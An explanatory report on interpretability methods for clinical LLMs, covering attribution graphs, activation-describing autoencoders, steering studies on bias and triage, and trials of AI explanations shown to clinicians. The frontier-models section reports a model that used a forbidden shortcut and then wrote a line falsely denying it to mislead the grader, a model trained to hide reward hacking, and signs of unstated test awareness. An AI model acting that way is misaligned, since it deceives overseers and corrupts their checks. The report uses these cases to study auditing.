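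The replacement is imperfect. In a small 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. For any one prompt, researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, much like the terms of a regression, but these contributions hold only for that prompt. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes those with little influence on the answer.

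In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When prompted for one other symptom to ask about, the model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine.

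Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but the graph contained a group of features that normally respond to discussion of it. Features for pregnancy contributed most to this group, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then contributed to features for visual problems and protein in the urine. A weaker set of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen.

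To test the path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. They had chosen and labelled the groups of features before they measured the effect, so they could not have adjusted the labels to fit the result.

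This is good evidence that the model's choice of question depended on an unstated diagnosis. The rationale it wrote afterwards also named preeclampsia, which agrees with the main path in the graph. But this was a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis, and the simplified graph leaves out many other active features.

Another of their cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man had a month of fatigue and breathlessness, and his ankles swelled by the evening. The model chose to ask about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness contributed to its features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also contributed to the choice, but none of the listed symptoms contributed much to them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced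 its choice. A doctor would not have seen this uncertainty in the model's tidy rationale, which explained how chest pain would change the diagnosis and its urgency.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a clearer case of a model misdescribing its own method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5, and together they gave 95.

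Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools and would have given the right answer, but it isn't what the graph showed. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed because it produced correct answers.

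The model gave this explanation after answering in one word, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unfaithful. But a doctor who asks a model why it made a recommendation is in the same position as the researchers, and may get the textbook method instead of the one the model used.

### How much circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method copies attention from the original model, it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Reading a graph usually takes an experienced researcher an hour or two, and testing it can take longer.

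The graphs are therefore much better at finding an influence than at ruling one out. If apixaban appeared in the graph for the 76-year-old and suppressing it changed the advice, her doctor would have good evidence that the drug influenced the advice. Its absence from the graph would be much weaker evidence that it had no influence, because the method might have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise see a significant chance that the method would miss a dangerous computation in a safety audit.

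The transcoder may also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy network whose real steps were known and found that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with direct links that gave the same output. In the preeclampsia case, such an error would make the symptoms seem to lead straight to the question about vision, without a diagnosis in between. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real LLMs. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing, so other groups can look for this error.

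### Describing activations in words

Some newer methods translate activations directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two adapted copies of an LLM. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a short description. The second is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone, and the first is trained to write descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

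That goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so both copies first learned from ordinary summaries of text, before the main training, and a penalty kept the later descriptions close to that style. The descriptions are mostly readable, but they often include false details, such as a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for broad themes, which are more reliable. Unreliable details would be a problem in medicine, where a description might be trustworthy about a patient taking an anticoagulant but not about the drug being apixaban.

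The descriptions have still helped researchers find real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find faulty training examples that paired an English prompt with an answer still in its original language.

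In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The model was right, but a doctor who asks an LLM to use a dose calculator would want to know if the dose came from somewhere else.

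Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description may still be wrong about what those activations do. For example, descriptions often indicated that Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Such descriptions were less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as support for their reading. Šekrst and Geld reply that activations that only registered artificial wording would behave the same way.

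*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether one publicly released system could distinguish correct accounts from false ones. The second copy of the LLM reconstructed activations from each account, and the account whose reconstruction was closer to the real activations won. The correct account beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such cases, that isn't clearly better than guessing. The system had written the supposedly correct accounts itself, so some of them may have contained errors too. Even so, a doctor needs this kind of distinction, for instance between a patient who takes apixaban and one who has stopped taking it.

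Researchers can also train an LLM to answer questions about another model's activations, as *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes. They could then ask whether the activations indicate that the patient takes an anticoagulant. But the question may suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such systems, simple changes in a question's wording moved the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and the systems sometimes gave confident but invented answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can also leave such systems unable to detect particular concepts, so a "no" may not mean that the concept is absent.

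### Evidence from frontier models

Most comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods use small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. There is less evidence from the most capable models, and most of it comes from their developers. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one case during training, Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, then added a line to its code saying that it had not. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader, although the model never wrote that this was its aim.

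Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the cause of a model's odd behaviour when the researchers already knew the answer. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Natural language autoencoders helped the agent succeed even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

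These audits looked for misconduct and strange behaviour, but did not check whether the reasons a model gives for medical advice match its internal computation. In the preeclampsia case, researchers did check this, for one prompt on a model that is now two years old. Anthropic's researchers have released natural language autoencoders for several open models, so a hospital that runs one of these models could try the method on its own cases. A hospital that uses a closed commercial model would have to ask the developer to do it.

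## Clinical studies that inspect or alter LLM internals

Few researchers have tried these methods on clinical questions, and they have used fairly small open models. Most of the models below are Gemma or Qwen models with 2 to 30 billion weights, and all are much weaker than the best systems of December 2026.

### A race feature that also responds to "cocaine"

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for representations of patients' race in two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models, converted the activations into sparse autoencoder features, and trained a classifier to predict from those features whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier had to rely mostly on other clues. In both models, the most predictive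 feature was one for African American ethnicity, which alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

The passages that activated this feature most strongly included the words "Black" and "African American", and conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour. They also mentioned cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b. They had to read the clinical passages to learn this, because the public labels for such features come from general text and can be misleading. For example, one feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements.

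They then steered the models with the race feature. For each of 500 patients, a model had to state the patient's race, answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and give its reasoning. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

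None of the steered reasoning contained a race-related term. In one example, the model's reasons were that the patient was stressed and took medication for a mental health condition. A doctor would have seen the patient's supposed race, which the prompt required at the top of the output, but nothing in the reasoning connected it to the prediction.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit a strong influence, but weaker evidence about race. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it may have acted like adding a fight with the police to the notes. Ahsan and Wallace also chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers without garbling the text. The 51 and 80 points therefore show how much the feature can change a model's answers, not how much race normally affects them. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because it used different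 layers and the features for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell".

### Removing the influence of race

Changing the patient's race in the notes gives a more natural estimate. Ahsan and Wallace described patients as Black or white in otherwise identical notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. Describing the patient as Black instead of white multiplied the larger model's odds of answering "yes" by about 1.7 for uterine fibroids. It multiplied the smaller model's odds by about 1.2 for cocaine abuse and for high blood pressure in pregnancy. In another set of cases, where every patient should have received pain medication, the larger model was less likely to offer it to Black patients and the smaller model was more likely to.

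Fibroids are more common among Black women, so a higher estimate for them isn't obviously biased. Ahsan and Wallace reply that the task was to find evidence in the patient's own history, and that a model that uses race anyway should disclose it.

The researchers tried two remedies, deleting race features from the models' activations and adding an instruction to the prompt. Deletion worked better when the models only had to invent a patient with a given condition. Before any change, 85% to 99% of the invented patients were Black, depending on the condition. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64% to 84%, and deleting the main race feature reduced it to 46% to 73%.

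On the clinical tasks, deleting seven to nine race-related features did not change the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five. In the cocaine test, the instruction shifted the model towards answering "yes" for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, with real notes, race is spread across many features and entangled with clinical facts. If so, deleting enough features to remove race would also delete information that the model needs.

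### Directions for 17 chapters of disease

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used existing hospital billing codes as labels. Trained coders assign these codes after a hospital stay, using the International Classification of Diseases, which groups them into broad chapters such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The researchers sorted 8,617 discharge summaries into 17 chapters by main diagnosis and ran them through 11 Qwen and Gemma models. For each chapter, they compared the average strengths of sparse autoencoder features between summaries inside and outside the chapter, and turned the difference into a direction in the model's activations.

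Even single features separated the chapters well, with the best reaching AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A probe that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models. Only two or three of the ten best features for a chapter in the Qwen models responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", so the features did not just detect disease names. On average, fewer than one of the ten responded to notes from the neighbouring chapter.

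The researchers tested whether the directions affect answers by asking each model to pick the right chapter from a lettered list while steering it towards the correct one. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by at most 2 in the Gemma models. For two Gemma models, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The study used four controls to test other explanations for the effect. A direction built from shuffled labels tests whether the procedure finds something useful even without real diagnoses. The direction of a wrong chapter tests whether any push towards medical content helps, and a random direction tests whether any disturbance helps. The last control pushes directly towards the correct letter, to test whether the chapter direction works only by doing the same. This control did not reproduce the effect, and the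 chapter directions beat random ones in nine of the 11 models.

The summaries used in the task still contained the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the models had usually read the answer. The printed list of options also pairs many chapter names with another chapter's codes. For example, "Circulatory" appears with 460–519, the codes for respiratory disease. No option covers injuries. If the models saw this list, steering may partly have resolved confusion that the prompt created.

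Three of the models also wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 patients each. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1, 1.2 and 2.3 more diagnoses in the right chapter per hundred cases. Steering towards a wrong chapter made the models worse, so the gains depend on knowing the right chapter in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often does, because it knows which department is asking. But a patient on a heart ward can have pneumonia, and steering by department would then push the model away from the diagnosis the doctors had missed.

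Adding a sentence to the prompt may have as large an effect. In the multiple-choice test, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised its accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, while naming the wrong specialty lowered it only slightly.

### Does an organ system explain a diagnosis?

Suppose an LLM diagnoses a breathless patient with a blood clot in the lung, which the coding system counts as a circulatory disease. An active circulatory direction would show that the model was treating the case as circulatory, but the direction would also be active if the model had diagnosed heart failure. The doctor wants to know whether the model relied on the patient's swollen calf or on a colleague's guess in the notes, and why it ruled out pneumonia, but cannot learn either from the direction. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the preeclampsia case, by contrast, they could follow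 contributions from the pregnancy and the blood pressure to one specific disease.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose broad chapters because they doubted that the models' features could distinguish thousands of specific codes. This was a sensible start, but it means they located general topics rather than specific diagnoses.

Knowing the topic could still help to catch answers that stray from the question. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared answers by Qwen3.5-27B to orthopaedic questions, without knowing how the researchers had prompted it. They preferred the answer with the more active musculoskeletal direction 56% of the time, which could be chance, but 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs where the activity differed most. The measure predicted their preference best when one answer came from the plain model and the other from a model told to act as a different kind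 of specialist. Answers given in those roles sometimes brought in the specialist's own field, such as blood diseases in a case of back pain, so the direction may mainly have detected answers that were off topic.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) report a large gap between what an LLM encodes and what it outputs. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe trained on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract the 45% from the AUROC and describe the result as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

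An AUROC and a detection rate measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little. Overall accuracy, a fairer comparison, was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model. The scoring also understated the model's performance. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", and counted a hazard as missed if the model advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better program, the detection rate rose to 73%, so about half of the 79 recorded misses were scoring errors.

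The probe could do well by telling a physician's prose from a real patient's message. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Classifying every physician-written case as a hazard and every other case as harmless would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83.

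Basu and colleagues do not report how well the probe did within each source, but their figures imply a rough minimum for each. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe misranked about 1.8% of all pairs of one hazard and one harmless case. Even if all those errors fell among the physician-written cases, the AUROC there would be about 0.92, so a case's source can't explain the whole result. For the real messages, which are the cases that resemble actual use, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.70.

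The probe also reached 0.964 at the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, so much of the signal was probably in the words themselves. A simple classifier trained on the text might have done nearly as well. The probe was also trained on physicians' labels of which messages were hazards, so its success does not show that the model had identified them. Some gap between the probe's results and the model's answers probably remains, since the model missed 27% of the hazards even under the better scoring.

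### Four attempts to correct the misses

One of the correction methods needs a special kind of LLM. A concept-bottleneck model passes its computation through a layer of named concepts that people can read and change. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 medical concepts. It gives each concept c a strength a between 0 and 1, and passes on

f = Σ a_c e_c

where e_c is a fixed list of numbers for that concept. If a message described a swelling throat and the concept "anaphylaxis" had a strength of only 0.02, a doctor could in principle see the mistake, raise the strength to 0.9 and get a better answer. That would give an LLM some of the advantages of the pneumonia model whose curves Caruana could edit.

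In practice, the concepts hardly mattered. Of all the strengths, 99.92% were below 0.01, and the relevant hazard concepts averaged 0.053 for hazards the model detected and 0.051 for those it missed. The useful information apparently reached the output without passing through the named concepts. The table shows results for this method and three others.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
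|---|---|---|---|
| Set 20 hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set 20 random concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthen 20 sparse autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push activations at layer 22, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Push activations at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
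| Push activations at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push activations at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |

Switching off hazard concepts should not help a model notice hazards, and switching off random concepts did just as well. Steerling-8B's answers were apparently sampled randomly, so many of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The model was also poor at triage before any concepts were switched off, catching 35% of hazards and raising false alarms on 30% of harmless cases. A better concept-bottleneck LLM might respond differently.

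The sparse autoencoder that Basu and colleagues used had little chance of working. They trained it on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active per token, compared with 100 in the autoencoders that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for Qwen models. Strengthening 20 features changed no classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may have been too weak. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had the same difficulty with Gemma-3-4B-it. At one strength, their intervention changed 13 of 1,624 answers, while a random direction changed 12. A much stronger intervention, scaled to that model, changed 118.

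The most successful method used the direction from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 misses and lost 4 correct detections. Basu and colleagues calculated this direction from the same hazards on which they tested it, so it might do worse on new ones. They report the effect only on hazards, so pushing the model towards "hazard" could also have caused many false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. Some of the 19 corrections may be only changes of wording that the scoring program happened to recognise.

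Basu and colleagues think changing a model's weights through further training may work better than adjusting its activations directly. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoder features to guide such training, but according to *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), mostly for general tasks rather than clinical risk prediction.

### When the answer format causes the error

Some apparent failures at triage may come from the question format. In one benchmark that required a letter as the answer, the model underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. A later study tested several leading models on an asthma emergency, asking for either a letter or free text. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the right letter in 0% to 24% of runs, but gave the right advice every time in free text. Two Claude models did no worse with letters than with free text.

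*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of this effect inside three smaller models. Each model read 60 cases, followed by either four lettered options or none. The researchers also trained probes to tell from the activations whether a case might need emergency care. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from lettered answers to free text, and the probes' AUROCs.

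| Model | Change with free text | Probe on the case text (letters / free text) | Probe just before the answer (letters / free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Free text helped only the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped, but this could be chance. On the lettered test, Gemma often chose "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was 24 to 48 hours. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its free-text result. The layout of the options therefore contributed a lot to Gemma's errors on the lettered test, but the format does not explain the other two models' errors.

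Fraile Navarro and colleagues also followed three medical features in each model. These were most active on the case text and had nearly the same strength in both formats. This fits the idea that the format affects the choice of answer and not the reading of the case, but it doesn't test that idea. An LLM processes text from left to right, and the options came after the case, so the activations on the case text had to match for every feature, as the researchers acknowledge. Putting the options first would have tested whether the format changes how a model reads the case. They tried an instruction-first order only in a separate analysis, which predicted the cases where a model would switch between right and wrong answers.

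Just before the answer, the medical features were inactive, and descriptions from a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 12B were mainly about the quiz format in all 60 cases. Urgency was also harder to read at that point. But the table shows a similar drop with free text, so the drop alone can't explain why answers differ between formats. The model's later layers can also still use the case text. When the researchers suppressed the format features or steered against the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

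### Encoded, used and correctable

A probe shows only that information is encoded. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a way to measure how much a model uses a feature at the strengths it normally has, and they tested it on general questions. In clinical terms, take a note c₁ about a Black patient and an identical note c₀ about a white patient. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the strengths of a race feature on the two notes, and let Y(c, Z) be the model's tendency to answer "yes" to note c when researchers set the feature to Z. If Δ is the average difference between the answers to the unaltered notes, then

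installed share = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removed share = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installed share of 1 means that setting the feature in the white patient's note to its strength in the other note reproduces the whole racial gap. A removed share of 1 means that the reverse change eliminates the gap.

Che and Li applied these tests to a feature in Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to declining questions about unfamiliar people and films. Strong steering with the feature raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. At natural strengths, however, the installed share was 0.12 and the removed share was 0.07, neither distinguishable from zero. A set of 147 grammar features in another small model scored about 0.95 on both measures, so the tests can detect features that a model uses.

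Ahsan and Wallace's results allow a similar estimate for race. Setting the race features to zero removed about 10% of the racial gap for uterine fibroids and about 17% for high blood pressure in pregnancy. The comparison is rough because they did not exchange natural values and the belligerence test was a different task. Still, a feature that could raise predictions of belligerence by 80 points seems to account for little of race's ordinary effect.

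The two shares can also differ greatly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction for unfamiliar names had an installed share of 0.89 and a removed share of 0.07, perhaps because other parts of the network carried the same information. A hospital that found a similar direction for race could use it to make an answer biased, but could not use it to prevent a biased answer.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could read the disease chapter at almost every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base. Going from the weakest to the strongest steering changed the probability of the correct letter by 28 percentage points at some layers, but by only 2 at others that encoded the chapter about equally well. The most extreme case was II-Medical-8B, a medical version of a Qwen model. It gave the same letter for about 98% of notes, even though its activations separated the correct chapter from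 the wrong ones more strongly than those of any other model in the study. Steering it towards the correct chapter raised the probability of the correct letter from 6% to 13.5%, which is still too low for the model to be useful.

An error is correctable in practice only if the fix works on new patients before anyone knows the right answer, and creates fewer errors than it removes. None of the steering methods has met both conditions on clinical cases. The remedy that worked best against racial bias was a sentence Ahsan and Wallace added to the prompt, which required no access to the model's internals.

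Information encoded in an LLM can be useful even if the LLM uses it poorly or not at all. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. This would help if the probe caught hazards that the LLM misses. The probe would first have to work well on real messages, and their study had only 12 of these with a hazard. It would also have to outperform an ordinary classifier that reads the same text.

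## Experiments on clinicians who are shown explanations

An LLM's stated reasons could improve a doctor's decisions even if they are unfaithful. The reasons might remind her of a finding she had overlooked, or contain a medical mistake that makes her distrust a wrong answer. A faithful explanation could also fail to help, because she might not read it or know what to do with it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give doctors cases with and without them and compare how many decisions are correct.

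### Heat maps and a biased model

The usual reference point is an experiment that did not involve LLMs. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the AI made a prediction, 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation and 231 did not.

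According to Patient Safety Learning (2023), the normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, while the biased model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant and still left clinicians about 9 points less accurate than with no AI. Few of these clinicians seem to have benefited from the explanations, which marked part of the image and could have helped them notice when a prediction was based on the wrong area.

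Other image studies have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's predictions, then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added. The second increase was not significant, and practice could explain it, since the heat maps always came last.

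Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy in one study but not in another. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone (P = 0.013). An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that such explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but not their accuracy.

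### Three formats of LLM advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues varied how an LLM presented its advice. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

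The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One kind gave a single diagnosis with at most a brief reason. Another listed five possible diagnoses and commented on each. The third gave a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. In the last two columns, the first figure is for outputs with a correct explanation and the second is for outputs with an incorrect one.

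| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice (points) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90% / 81% | 25% / 31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 88% / 75% | 63% / 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% / 94% | no cases / 30% |

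Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) more than the brief diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a brief diagnosis (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the LLM's errors.

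Radiologists who saw lists followed wrong advice far more often, which may be a good reason to avoid lists. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with lists, compared with five with the brief diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, and the errors in those seven cases may have been more plausible.

A simpler explanation for much of the 7.2 points is that the step-by-step advice was more often correct. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. One more correct answer in 20 could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points.

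Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of being right (1.1 to 2.5) compared with those shown the brief format. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists' accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with brief diagnoses, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. A separate adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills left step-by-step reasoning with a 7.0-point advantage over the brief format, but the interval included zero (−0.9 to 14.9).

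The evidence for the 12.2-point gain over no advice is much stronger, though dropout may explain some of the gain. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 didn't finish, and the format may have affected who dropped out. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so radiologists could have become more accurate just by copying it more often.

### Lay people and primary care doctors

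*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested explanations on people with very different amounts of training. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave its prediction for every photograph and was right for exactly 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

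On average, AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. After adjustment, that harm was 4.8 points (0.3 to 9.3) greater than with the prediction alone.

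GPT-4V was explaining another network's prediction, as GPT-4 was in the survey by Hou and Wang, so its reasons weren't tied to the classifier's computation. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's reasons rarely mentioned features that weren't there but often relied on signs that were faint or only partly present, and a lay reader has little chance of catching this. They also acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

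The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, but this 8.1-point difference could be due to chance (interval −4.4 to 20.7). Written reasons did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. When the classifier was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation.

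Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and argue that medical knowledge protects doctors from misleading explanations. That may be partly right, since medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task. But when doctors are right only 11.5% of the time, their accuracy can't fall much. A wrong prediction that moves a doctor from one incorrect diagnosis to another doesn't change her score.

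Wrong advice greatly reduced doctors' accuracy on a task they normally do well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the drop, but very experienced radiologists still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

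The primary care doctors were also less resistant when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. When the advice included written reasons, seeing it first added 19 percentage points to the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice.

### How persuasion can raise or lower accuracy

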